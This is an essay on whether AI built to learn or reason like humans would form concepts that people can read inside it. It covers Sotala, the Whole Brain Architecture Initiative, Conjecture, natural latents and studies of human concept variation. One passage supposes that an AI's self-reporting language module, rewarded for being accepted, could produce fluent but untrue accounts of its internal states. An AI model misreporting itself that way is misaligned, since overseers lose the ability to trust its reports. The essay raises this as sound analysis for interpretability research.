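# Whether human-like cognition would give AI concepts that humans can read

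## The argument, its terms and the people who make it

An engineer can print out every number in a trained neural network and still not know what it has learned or why it gave one answer rather than another. Most interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside such networks after they have been trained. Some researchers have instead proposed building AI systems that think as people do. They argue that such a system would divide the world into the same categories people use, such as trees, debts and betrayals, and that people could then look inside and follow its thinking.

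An obvious objection is that people already think like humans, yet nobody can read a person's beliefs by looking inside their brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like designs, expects a machine that learns as the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) does to end up with a vast unlabelled structure, about as hard to read as a deep network. Whether he or the optimists are right depends on which step of the argument is being considered, and its supporters usually leave some steps unstated.

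### Three premises

To get from "it thinks like us" to "we can follow its thinking", one needs all of the following:

1. Sharing: an AI that learns or thinks as people do will form the concepts that people form.
2. Reading: people who look inside that AI can recognise those concepts there.
3. Coverage: what people recognise is enough to tell what the AI believes and plans, and it stays enough as the AI goes on learning.

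Shared concepts are not necessarily readable. Two sisters who grew up in the same house have nearly all their everyday concepts in common, but a neurosurgeon looking at one sister's exposed brain could not find "betrayal" in it. Reading some of a machine's concepts also does not guarantee coverage of the ones that determine its behavior. Suppose an inspector examines a machine that handles customer complaints and correctly identifies "customer", "late delivery" and "refund". If refunds actually depend on another learned quantity that she has missed, she may still be unable to predict what the machine will do.

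Sharing also has a weak and a strong form. If H is the set of concepts people have and M is the set the machine uses, the weak form holds that H lies roughly inside M, so the machine has a counterpart for each human concept. The strong form adds that M lies roughly inside H, so the machine has few other concepts. Proponents mostly argue for the weak form. Coverage needs something close to the strong form, or a way to explain the machine's extra concepts in human terms, because a plan can use concepts that people lack even if the machine also has "tree" and "debt". One agent can also have several ways of describing the same thing. A physicist thinks of a table as furniture at dinner and as atoms at work, and following her reasoning requires knowing which description she is using.

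### The vocabulary

A concept is a category that a mind or a machine uses to group things and to draw inferences about them ("abstraction" means the same). Someone who recognizes a shape in the fog as a tree can infer that it has bark and roots. A representation is the pattern of activity or connections that carries a concept in a brain or a network, such as the neurons that fire when a person sees a dog, hears one bark or thinks of one. The same concept can have different representations. The number nine can be written in Roman numerals or in binary, and someone who can read one may not be able to read the other.

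A world model is the set of learned concepts, and links between them, that a system uses to predict and plan. A person's world model links "glass" and "dropped" to "broken", which is why people try to catch a glass when they drop it. A world model that a system learns for itself has no labels, so no brain cell or number in a trained network is marked "glass".

Researchers who study artificial networks usually look for features. A feature is a single unit, or a fixed weighting of many units (a "direction"), that represents one property of the input. If **a** is the list of the n units' activities and **w** is the list of their weights, the weighted sum **w**·**a** measures how strongly the property is present. In a network that sorts photographs, one such sum might rise whenever the picture contains fur.

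Networks often represent more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. Two units can hold three features if their directions lie 120 degrees apart, but each feature then leaks into the readings of the other two (the cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2). Under superposition, single units respond to unrelated things, such as fur and staircases. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the features. It might rewrite the activity of 1,000 units as 20,000 features, only a few dozen of them active at once, in the hope that "fur" and "staircase" come out separately.

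The later steps of the argument use three more terms. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems agree on which things are similar and which are different, as when both judge a wolf to be more like a dog than like a teapot. Introspection is a mind reporting on its own states through access to them, as when a person notices that she is hungry. If she concluded that she was hungry because she had taken a second helping, she would be inferring it from her behaviour. Continual learning is learning during use, as when a doctor updates her picture of a patient from visit to visit.

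### What "human-like" and "readable" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from two ambiguous adjectives, "human-like" and "brain-like". A designer can make a machine "human-like" by copying any of three things. The first is the brain's wiring, meaning which regions there are and how they connect. The second is the learning rule, the procedure by which the cortex changes with experience, with the contents left for experience to supply. The third is the steps of human reasoning, meaning the considerations a person would go through, in an order a person would recognise. Copying these steps doesn't require copying the brain. "Brain-like AI" covers likeness of wiring and likeness of learning rule. "Human-like cognition" means thinking that resembles people's in its concepts and steps, whatever machinery produces it. A machine can have one kind of likeness without the others. For example, it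 may have a brain's layout but fill every region with an ordinary deep network that learns very differently from a brain.

"Readable" also has more than one meaning. It can mean that people can tell which part of a machine does what, or that they can tell what the contents of a part mean. A company's organisation chart shows a visitor which office runs the payroll, but not who is about to lose their job. The argument depends on knowing what the contents mean. Here, a concept is readable if a person with full access to the system's internals can find it, name it correctly and use it to predict what the system will do.

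Claims about transparency in brain-inspired systems are often about how the systems are divided into parts. Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, have built a language model called MiCRo out of four specialised modules inspired by regions of the human brain. GGBA's *EPFL researchers build a brain-inspired AI model that is more transparent* (2026) presents the design as a step away from "black box" AI and towards more control for the user. It is useful to know which module does which job, but each module is itself a large learned network, and dividing the model into four does not label anything inside the modules.

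### Copying how the brain forms concepts

Kaj Sotala took up the question because he was worried about values. To act well, an AI may have to respect things like well-being or rights, which nobody can formally define. A 2015 workshop on AI and ethics accepted his paper "Concept learning for safe autonomous AI" while he was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. In the paper's abstract, Sotala points to evidence that a fairly small number of rules and mechanisms account for how people's brains form concepts. If so, engineers might be able to give an AI similar rules and have it learn similar concepts.

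The proposal rests on a distinction between rigorously defining a concept and specifying it, which Sotala clarified for puzzled readers in *My new paper*. A rigorous definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a thing to fall under the concept. Specifying a concept can be much less demanding, since one can build a system that learns the concept for itself. One reader illustrated the difference with the moon, which a teacher can either describe exactly or point at.

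All of this supports sharing but not reading. It even makes reading harder in one respect, because a concept that the machine learns from people pointing to examples has no written definition for an inspector to consult. Sotala did not claim otherwise. His list of major challenges, most of which concern sharing, includes the need to compare the conceptual representations of humans and AI systems.

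A few months later, Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015) gave a reason why AIs and humans might share concepts even if the AI does not copy the brain. There may be one best way to organise the data for a given task and kind of data, and good learners would then tend towards it however they are built. Jacob Cannell, replying under the post, thought this was almost inevitable because, he argued, the range of possible solutions narrows to one as learners approach the optimum. He cited the filters for edges at particular angles that the primary visual cortex learns and that machine vision systems also learn from natural images.

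Sotala replied that the inference to shared concepts also assumes that the same organisation is best for living cells and for digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to that organisation. He thought the first assumption was probably false if taken literally, and he expected the truth of the second to vary by domain. People combine sight and touch in a nearly statistically optimal way, but he saw no reason to expect the same for abstract mathematics, which is too recent for evolution to have prepared the brain for it. The argument therefore works best for perception, where little is at stake. The concept of "rights" is arguably more like mathematics than like perception, so the argument may not apply to it as well.

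In the same post Sotala suggested how one might force the match. Researchers would record a person's brain activity for various concepts and train a classifier, a program that sorts patterns into categories, to tell from a recording which concept is present. They would then train the AI on its ordinary predictions under an extra constraint: the same classifier, applied to the AI's internal activity, must pick out the right concepts there too. One can write the quantity to minimise as

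prediction error + λ × classifier error,

where λ sets how much the match counts. This is the point at which Sotala's programme gets nearest to the reading premise, because the classifier would serve as a dictionary from internal patterns to names. The dictionary would contain only those concepts that someone had recorded in a human brain, and the machine's activity would have to come in a form comparable to brain recordings. Nor does a match on the recorded concepts rule out other concepts elsewhere in the machine.

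The coverage premise came up in the same discussion. Cannell proposed attaching a language network to the AI's compressed record of its own internal states and training it to put those states into sentences, so that the machine's stream of thought would be recorded in a text file. Sotala objected that the AI's world model would keep changing, so the language network would need constant retraining, and nobody would have reliable examples to retrain it on because nobody would know for certain what the new concepts corresponded to. Cannell answered that one could train everything together and let the speech module adapt as the rest of the system changed, using the same kind of reward that trains the machine's other outputs. This might keep the sentences fluent without keeping them true, because a module rewarded for communicating well with people learns to produce sentences that people accept,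 and people can check those sentences only if they already have some other way of reading the machine.

By 2016 Sotala had become interested in systems that nobody had designed to be brain-like. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, describes a project on teaching AI systems human values through human-like concept learning, with a recommended grant of $20,000. According to the project summary, concepts in deep learning systems already seem similar to those that psychologists have documented, because both are arranged in hierarchies. The project would use existing deep learning methods for moral concepts. If the observation about similarity is right, it supports the sharing premise but weakens the wider argument. Ordinary deep networks are the standard example of machines that people cannot read, so if they already share human concepts, something other than a lack of shared concepts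 must make them unreadable.

### Copying how the brain is wired

The boldest claim about readability comes from the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit that wants to build general AI by combining machine learning modules according to the brain's plan. The Initiative's chairperson, Hiroshi Yamakawa, credited AI built this way with "intrinsic high interpretability" and compatibility with people in his call for participants in the *1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, held in July 2024. He gave no argument there, though one would not expect much argument in a workshop invitation.

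Yamakawa came closer to giving a reason in an older interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He said people would find it comparatively easy to communicate with an AI designed to think like a human, even if it had surpassed human intelligence. He also described a practical merit of the approach. Nobody can separate by hand the many interconnected learned features that produce general intelligence, but engineers can still separate the functional parts of a machine modeled on the brain. His remark about communication concerns only talking to the machine, and people can talk to each other without reading each other's neurons. His remark about parts is relevant to looking inside the machine, but judging it requires knowing where the parts get their names.

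*The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) describes how the initiative gives programmers a brain reference architecture instead of asking them to read neuroscience papers. This standard specification has two layers. The lower layer maps anatomy as a graph whose nodes are circuits and whose arrows are bundles of nerve fibres. The smallest node is a "uniform circuit", a population of mostly identical neurons in one region. Yamakawa chose this middle scale because whole organs such as the neocortex are too coarse a guide for rebuilding what the brain does, while including the chemistry inside a neuron adds work and complication. The upper layer is a software diagram, which he calls a hypothetical component diagram. Its boxes represent functions, and named signals run between them. Each box and signal corresponds to something in the anatomy.

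His worked example is the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Neuroscientists have long compared them to a learning scheme called actor-critic, in which one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward lies ahead. What drives the learning is the gap between successive predictions, the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the system's estimate of future reward before the step, V(s′) is its estimate afterwards, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Yamakawa's diagram maps one population of neurons in the striatum to the component that calculates the values of actions, and the dopamine signal from another region, the substantia nigra, to the signal that carries δ.

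No such account exists for most of the brain, so the initiative constructs one in three steps. Researchers first collect the anatomy around a region, determine the region's overall function, and check that some component diagram could produce its outputs from its inputs. They then break that function into smaller ones in as many ways as they can think of that fit the anatomy. Finally, they reject the candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. The remaining candidates supply the labels, and programmers build the software to match, starting with simple rule-based components and replacing them one at a time with components that learn.

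This does let people read some of what a machine represents. In a machine built to the basal ganglia diagram, an engineer could monitor the signal marked δ and see, moment by moment, whether things were going better or worse than predicted. The engineer would know what is being represented at least where modules connect, which ordinary end-to-end networks do not offer by design. The labels can also be tested, since Yamakawa proposes checking whether each finished component behaves as the diagram requires.

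Still, it falls well short of "intrinsic high interpretability". Yamakawa says the diagrams are hypothetical and may not match what the brain does, and the initiative accepts rival accounts of the same circuit. He adds that machine learning components often behave differently from what the designer imagined, and that the difficulty of controlling them grows rapidly when a system combines several. Most importantly, he takes the labels from anatomy and design because the brain's activity is so hard to read. The traditional way to find out what a circuit does is to look for neural activity that goes along with something recognisable in the world. He observes that this works only in some parts of the brain, because activity in most of it mixes many kinds of information. A machine that copied the brain faithfully would presumably be hard to read for the same reason.

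Much of a person's conceptual knowledge resides in the neocortex, but labelling a neocortical circuit by its function reveals little about the concepts it handles. In *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*, Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues provide reference data for the six-layered circuit that recurs throughout the mammalian neocortex, and they assign it the function of cognitive inference. Even if they are right, the same description fits a patch of cortex that handles the concept of a tree and one that handles the concept of betrayal. To tell them apart, an inspector has to look at what each patch has learned.

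The initiative's later announcements are more modest than its 2024 announcement. Yamakawa's call for *The 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, in February 2025, describes the reference data as standardised design specifications and makes no claim about interpretability. Two months later, Yamakawa's *Invitation to Submit* (2025) asked for papers for a conference session called "Toward Safe Brain-Inspired AI". Its topics include sparse and modular brain-inspired networks, but also mechanistic interpretability and the use of brain imaging and cognitive models to interpret AI. Including work on interpretation makes sense only if brain-like AI still needs to be interpreted. For the third workshop, in November 2025, the programme of ICONIP, an international conference on neural information processing, describes the reference architecture as "designed to support interpretable, biologically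 grounded AI", which is much easier to defend than the earlier "intrinsic". None of these announcements withdraws the earlier claim.

Other researchers who look to the brain for help with AI safety have separated copying the brain from interpreting AI systems. The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats emulating the brain's representations and architecture as one path, and using the methods of neuroscience to interpret AI systems as another. In *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter, one of the roadmap's co-authors explains that the second path is appealing because neuroscientists have spent decades trying to understand tangled biological networks, and their tools can be applied to artificial ones. On this view, the tools would be just as useful on a network that didn't resemble a brain. The co-author also warns against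 assuming that everything about humans is safe, and sees no need to copy brains in their entirety.

### Copying how people reason

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, concluded that copying the brain is the wrong way to get a readable machine and wants to emulate the logic of human thought instead. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes machines that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Either a neural network or a conventional program can carry out a given step, as long as the step does what a human mind would logically do and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. The company calls computation that works without anyone understanding why "Magic", and its designers are to use as little of it as they can and record where it is.

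In a footnote to the proposal, Conjecture discusses simulated copies of human brains, which some people regard as a comparatively safe kind of AI. It replies that such a copy would be safe only because people trust the process that made it, and that the copy itself would be a black box. A perfect copy of a person's brain would have all of that person's concepts, so the sharing premise would hold fully. Conjecture has good reason to favor human-like machines, but it still expects that people would be unable to read the copy.

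Conjecture tries to design AI systems that humans can read, rather than assuming that human-like cognition will make them readable. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes systems that show how they work in language a user can follow. They are assembled from separate components, with large language models trained for narrow tasks and used sparingly. Engineers work out the steps of human reasoning explicitly, then build the most specific module that can carry out each one. If a step is wrong, the user can find and edit it. The company accepts that this approach is slower and that the results would be less powerful than the superintelligence other laboratories are pursuing.

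The scheme assumes that the written steps, rather than the remaining Magic, carry out the important parts of the system's thinking. If they don't, reading them won't tell the reader what the system is doing. Conjecture itself admits that a good deal of human intuition is Magic too, in that nobody at present understands it. A chess master can explain a move but often can't explain why that move, out of thirty legal ones, came to mind. An emulation of the master will need some component to supply the intuition. If that component is a learned network, the most interesting part of the thinking still can't be read, though Conjecture would at least know where that part is. It is hard to say how much of the thinking this would affect in practice, because the company announced that it would withhold most technical details to avoid helping its competitors, and neither document reports a test of whether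 users can predict such a system.

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, start from cognitive science and focus on collaboration more than danger. They want "thought partners", systems that can help a programmer, a doctor or a novelist think through a problem. A good partner should understand its user, be understandable to its user, and share with the user an adequate picture of the world. They doubt that scaling up language models will dependably produce such partners, because these models imitate what people say without reliably reproducing how people think. They propose instead to engineer the three properties explicitly, using structured models of the task, the world and the person.

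The basic tool is Bayesian inference. Imagine a kitchen assistant that watches a cook reach for the flour and has to work out what she is making. It computes

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal),

so that the probability of "bread" depends on how likely a bread-maker would be to reach for flour and on how likely bread was to begin with. In a program of this kind the goal is a variable, and a programmer gave it its name. Anyone who wants to know what the assistant thinks the cook is up to can look the variable up. Collins and colleagues would extend the method to beliefs, plans and conversation, with models in which speaker and listener each reason about what the other has in mind. For a machine to be understandable, they suggest, it should also take account of how people model one another, and of how much mental effort it is demanding of its partner.

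This is the most direct route to reading in any of the proposals, because the labels are there from the beginning. But it assumes that people share the program's concepts. Its variables are the ones cognitive scientists use to describe human thought, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their own field dispute some of the theories involved. If people do not reason with tidy structured models, the program will be readable without being especially human-like. An engineer might not mind, but the readability would then come from the programmer's labels rather than from any likeness to human thought. Collins and colleagues also ask for partners that people can "understand", but by this they mean partners that act legibly and communicate in ways people find intuitive. A machine could do both even if nobody could follow its internals.

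The thought-partner proposal has most left to show on coverage. It calls for models that keep evolving as new facts come in and as the user changes. Updating the probability of "bread" leaves the program as readable as before, but adding new concepts might make it harder to read. One of the ideas behind the proposal treats human learning as growing and editing theories written as programs, and a machine that learned this way would write new variables of its own. It could name each one, but a person would have to find out whether the name was right. The proposed toolkit also includes large language models, so some of a working thought partner's thinking may take place in a network without named variables.

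## Whether a mind that learns as people do would form human concepts

A machine that learns its own world model has no programmer to name its variables, so its concepts have to come from somewhere else. One possible source is the world, where trees resemble each other more than they resemble rocks, whoever is looking. Another is the learner's make-up, meaning its senses, drives and learning rule. People see hue as a circle in which violet shades back into red, although the two are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. Wavelength measurements alone give no reason to join those ends. Concepts can also come from other people. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a pawn, which is just a piece of wood until players agree on the rules of chess.

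How much a brain-like design would help an AI share human concepts depends on where those concepts mostly come from. If the world determines most of them, any good learner will find them, and designers don't need to copy the brain. If the learner's make-up determines them, copying the brain helps, provided that designers copy the right parts. If other people determine them, even a perfect artificial cortex would lack them if it had never interacted with people.

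### Trees and betrayals

Participants in an online forum argued about this in 2020, after one predicted that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they came to use human concepts. A critic objected that concepts do not lie on one scale from subhuman to superhuman, and that a machine would think in human terms only if its designers had worked from a detailed neurological model of people. The defender of the prediction replied that the world largely determines which concepts are worth having, and gave the example of "tree", a recurring pattern on Earth that attentive aliens would notice too. The defender said the same of "anger" and "sadness", since an observer can spot common patterns in human behaviour without having a human mind.

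Another participant accepted this for trees but not for betrayal. What counts as betrayal depends on how human minds work, which depends on the concepts other people hold. An AI would therefore probably share people's low-level concepts but be much less likely to share their high-level ones, unless its designers took steps to make it do so. This matters for safety because most things people value, such as loyalty or fairness, are high-level.

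The defender answered that early AI systems, at least, will have to deal with people, and that a system that deals with people needs the concept of betrayal just as a system that deals with Earth needs the concept of a tree. I find this fairly convincing as a claim about prediction.

A system that negotiates contracts will predict badly if it cannot tell a partner who broke a promise from one who never made one. But this argument relies on the system's contact with people, when its likeness to people was supposed to explain why it would form human concepts. It also leaves open what the system's concept of betrayal would include. A machine that only needs to forecast when customers will leave might do well with a category like "events after which people stop cooperating", which would cover insults and bankruptcies as well as betrayals.

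The critic also suspected a selection effect. People evolved among trees and gained from predicting them, so it is unsurprising that they find "tree" natural. If the world contained equally regular patterns that people could not conceive of, nobody would know. Entropy was already a useful concept before anyone thought of it, and human concepts may leave out other real patterns, just as maps usually show rivers but omit the rock formations beneath them.

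Both sides cited neural networks that classify photographs. The defender noted that they contain recognisable detectors for edges, curves and colours, and attributed their stranger high-level concepts to the narrow task. The critic thought the networks' mistakes were not much like people's, though a few were somewhat humanlike, such as mistaking a dark shiny stone for a sea lion. The critic also suggested comparing the networks with small children, who should have similarly poor concepts if the networks' concepts are merely poor. If children's concepts are instead different in kind, then learners at about the same level can have different sets of concepts.

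Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that training data inherits regularities from the world, and that a network copes with new cases to the extent that it has learned those regularities. But they also observe that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. A network can also learn a real regularity and still get the concept wrong. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) cite an example in *Concept Alignment*, in which an image classifier learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures appeared with snow.

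### One best way to organise the data

Jacob Cannell argued that good learners converge on one optimum. If this were right, it would rule out most of these alternatives. In the discussion under Sotala's post, he said that there is a single optimum for a given set of criteria, constraints (including computing power) and data. A brain and a machine can differ in all three. Another commenter asked whether anyone knows what criteria shaped human learning, so that engineers could build them into an AI, and how far the optimum would move if the engineers got them wrong. Someone else pointed out that brains are noisy and receive each input only once, while computers calculate accurately and can go through the same data many times.

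Two learners with identical criteria can still form different categories. If a learner may use only two categories for a box with equal numbers of red cubes, red balls, blue cubes and blue balls, it can sort them by colour or by shape. If both properties matter equally, either way achieves the best possible score. Cannell allowed for many equivalent encodings of the same optimum, but these are two different solutions, since an object's colour doesn't indicate its shape.

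Sotala himself doubted whether the same organisation suits both cells and digital computers, and whether evolution has brought the brain close to the best one. On evolution, Cannell replied that exact optimality matters less than performing well for the computing power available. He also denied that the brain needs evolved preparation for a subject like abstract mathematics. In his view, the cortex starts with random connections and uses the same general learning algorithms for everything from vision to physics.

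Sotala agreed that there was good evidence for such a general algorithm, but he expected evolution to have tuned its settings to the tasks that mattered to our ancestors. A different algorithm might be better at abstract mathematics and represent it differently, but be worse at everyday learning. Cannell conceded that highly effective specialised algorithms seem to exist for at least some domains. These points weaken the argument that every capable AI will share human concepts, because designers who want the best mathematician may not choose the cortex's way of learning. The argument is still reasonable for machines that copy the cortex's learning rule, get similar data and pursue similar goals.

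### When a translation must exist

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee one agent can translate its concepts into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different "latents". A latent is a variable that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, so it can serve as a concept. Alice wants to know when her latent must be a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses to explain the link between the two observations.

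Her latent, Λ, has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once Alice knows Λ, neither observation tells her anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε is a small tolerance, which is zero in the exact case.

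Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. Anyone can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once they know it, knowing the fine details of one chunk barely helps them predict those of a distant one.

A coin of unknown bias works in much the same way. Suppose someone tosses it 2,000 times and splits the tosses into two halves of 1,000. A person who does not know the bias can use the first half to predict the second, since 700 heads in one suggests about 700 in the other. The first half adds nothing if the person already knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so the bias mediates between the halves. It is also approximately redundant, because either half gives nearly the same estimate of it, usually to within about three percentage points.

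Other summaries of the tosses meet only one condition. The majority face is approximately redundant, because either half will usually reveal it, but it does not mediate. "Mostly heads" fits 550 heads as well as 950, so someone who knows only the majority face can still learn about the second half by looking at the first. A complete list of the first 1,000 tosses mediates trivially, because it leaves nothing to learn about the first half. It is not redundant, though, since nobody could reconstruct it from the second half.

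The central theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant one, because whatever the two halves have in common must pass through the mediator, and a redundant latent is something they have in common. The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that, if every bias is equally likely beforehand, one half of the tosses leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority face in the other half. A fair toss has one bit of uncertainty, and most of the 0.058 comes from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then implies that a person who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority face.

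So if Alice's latent is natural, she can in principle calculate it from any latent that Bob uses to explain the link between the observations. The guarantee holds only for natural latents, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice's can be calculated from either one alone only if it is redundant. If Bob's latent is natural too, each agent can calculate the other's.

None of this guarantees that anyone can find the translation. Bob might remember the raw list of tosses without storing the bias as a separate number. The bias could be computed from the list, but an inspector who did not know to count the heads would see only a long string of results. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem supports the weak form of sharing, since it concerns whether Bob has a counterpart for Alice's concept and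 does not limit what other concepts he has.

The assumptions also limit where it applies. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the observations and agree on how to divide them up. For example, a coin's bias is redundant across large batches of tosses but not across individual tosses, because a single toss gives little information about the bias. Many sets of observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

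"Oak" probably comes close to meeting the conditions. A botanist can recognise an oak from a leaf or a piece of bark, and knowing that the tree is an oak explains much of why that leaf and that bark go together. "Betrayal" fits the conditions less well. If a man sells his friend's secrets and the friend never finds out, the betrayal may show in the man's letters but not in the friend's behaviour, so the concept fails redundancy across those two observations. Two agents might still share the concept, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

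Wentworth and Lorell think concepts mostly converge in practice. One of their reasons is that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have picked out most of the candidate meanings before hearing the words. This is good evidence that people divide the world into similar concepts, but it does not show why. A baby lives in the same world as its parents and has the same kind of brain, and either could explain the similarity.

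### A cortex without a body or a childhood

Copying the cortex's learning rule would not copy the rest of a person. Sotala's 2015 paper listed the embodied nature of human thought, the vestiges of evolution and the social nature of concepts among the difficulties for his proposal. The abstract in *My new paper* called them "possible complications". A reader objected that the paper treated them as core problems, and Sotala agreed to change the word. The abstract that MIRI, his institute, later published calls them "major challenges".

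Embodiment matters because people's concepts include more than what things look like. A person's concept of a dog may include the feel of its fur and the movement of throwing a ball for it. A machine with cameras but no hands might tell dogs from wolves well and still lack that part of the concept. Rane and colleagues argue that two people can safely use the word "apple", even if one pictures a sweet red one and the other a tart green one, because both connect the word to similar bodily, social and linguistic experience. They regard models that connect text with images as a first step towards giving machines something similar.

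Using the same word doesn't guarantee having the same concept, as an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine shows. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the speaker does would fit each of these meanings. Most people would guess "rabbit" without noticing the alternatives, perhaps because rabbits move around as wholes, which any learner could notice, or perhaps because human perception picks out whole objects. In the second case, a machine would need that habit of perception too.

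Drives affect which situations a learner groups together. A small child finds the difference between adults and children important because adults can do much more to help or hinder what the child wants. Sotala quotes a worry from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) that an AI given the same praise and scolding as a child might generalise the concept of sharing differently, because children get it partly from an inherited disposition to return favours. The same worry seems to apply to betrayal. A machine that had never depended on anyone could learn when people use the word, but it would have no resentment of its own to guide it in unfamiliar cases.

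One reply is that the world makes certain concepts available and drives only select among them. An alien that had never seen Earth, or had no interest in its surface, would lack the concept "tree", but it wouldn't have a slightly different version of it. A sceptic in the 2020 forum debates doubted that concepts come in such separate units. If a program has to redraw a picture of a dog with only 100 colours, the best choice of colours shifts a little with the dog, the angle and the way the program measures error. Concepts might shift in the same way with a learner's values and senses.

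The defender of a fixed stock of concepts accepted that concepts could shift slightly but thought this harmless. Different clustering programs will draw the edges of clusters slightly differently, yet each will produce one of a few groupings, such as six separate clusters or two large ones. This is a fair answer for things that form well-separated clusters, though it is less reassuring for moral and legal concepts, where disputes are often about the edges. A learner with different drives might also form two large clusters where people form six.

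It is less clear how much evolution has built in. Sotala suggested that people have a specialised capacity for understanding one another, and cited the difficulties some autistic people have with it. Cannell thought that differences in the learning machinery explained autism more simply, and that specialised abilities develop through learning. If Cannell is right, an artificial cortex could acquire social concepts by spending time with people. Its designers would have much more to do if Sotala is right, because they would have to find and copy what evolution added as well as the learning rule.

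Even people, who have much the same bodies and brains, form different concepts depending on their upbringing. Traditional navigators in the Pacific imagine a third island away from their route and track its position against the stars as they sail. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators had great trouble understanding charts drawn from above. A human cortex alone is also evidently not enough to produce every ordinary human concept right away. Young children who watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into two glasses will say that the taller glass holds more because, as Rane and colleagues explain, they do not yet have the concept of volume.

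Language may supply much of what is missing. Rane and colleagues describe the developmental psychologist Susan Carey's theory that children first learn some words as placeholders and gradually fill them with meaning. They add that adults keep adjusting their concepts to one another in conversation. A machine that learns from human writing gets some of this without being built like a person. Sotala explains that a language system has to represent gender in some way to tell that "the king sat on his throne" is normal and "the king sat on her throne" is not. In *You Are What You Eat* (2015), Clark likewise doubted that the best machines trained on big data would be especially alien. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) have since found that language models' representations of concepts predict human judgements and align well with brain activity.

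Sotala anticipated the objection that systems that learn human concepts from human language reveal little about a machine that learns for itself. This objection is especially relevant to brain-like AI. An ordinary language model trained on millions of conversations about loyalty may end up with a more human concept of betrayal than an artificial cortex that learned alone in a simulated world.

### How far people share concepts with one another

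The sharing premise refers to "the" human concept of a thing, but people may not all have the same one. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, using common animals and American politicians. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each of them one target, such as "finch". The participant then saw pairs of other items from the same list of ten and chose the one more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each of the 36 pairs appeared twice so that the researchers could separate real differences between people from careless answers.

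People gave the same answer both times on 88% of the pairs. Marti and colleagues estimated how many different concepts lay behind the answers, using a statistical model that groups people with similar patterns of answers. The model is weighted toward fewer groups and adds another only if that improves its fit to the answers enough. As the sample for each word grew to about 100 people, the model found between 5 and 13 groups for the animals and between 9 and 19 for the politicians.

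The researchers then estimated how many variants their sample had missed, using a method that ecologists use to count species. The simplest version is

estimated total ≈ groups found + f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If an ecologist keeps finding species represented by a single animal, there are probably many more that she hasn't found. Marti and colleagues used a refined version and concluded that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns. According to Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, the researchers regard these figures as rough but probably conservative. A second experiment asked about features instead of similarities, with questions such as whether a penguin is noisy.

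The agreement figures that Marti and colleagues report are either mistaken or measure something other than simple agreement. They put the average agreement between different people at 50%, with a range from 33% to 62% across words, and take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share p of a large group chooses one of two answers, two random members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. An average of 50% would require almost every question to split people evenly, and 33% would be impossible. The count of variants does not depend on these figures, because the model uses people's answers and how consistent each person is with their own answers.

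The importance of the variants can also be overstated. Two people may know the same facts about penguins and point to the same animal at the zoo, yet one will group penguins with dolphins when thinking of them as swimmers, while the other will group them with finches when thinking of them as birds. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgements depend on the respect in which people compare things. Brain scans provide evidence that people have a good deal in common at a coarser level. Sotala describes an experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues (2011) in which a program learned to tell tools from dwellings using the brain activity of all but one participant as they read words. For 8 of the 12 people tested, the program could then make the same distinction using the remaining participant's brain activity as that person looked at drawings.

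A machine that shared human concepts would therefore share the coarse ones with nearly everyone and the finer distinctions with only some people. Concepts of politicians had more variants than concepts of animals, which suggests the problem may be worse for concepts tied up with people's values. An inspector might find "betrayal" in a machine and assume it matched her own concept when it matched someone else's. Participants in the study consistently overestimated how many other people would agree with them, so she would be unlikely to suspect the mismatch.

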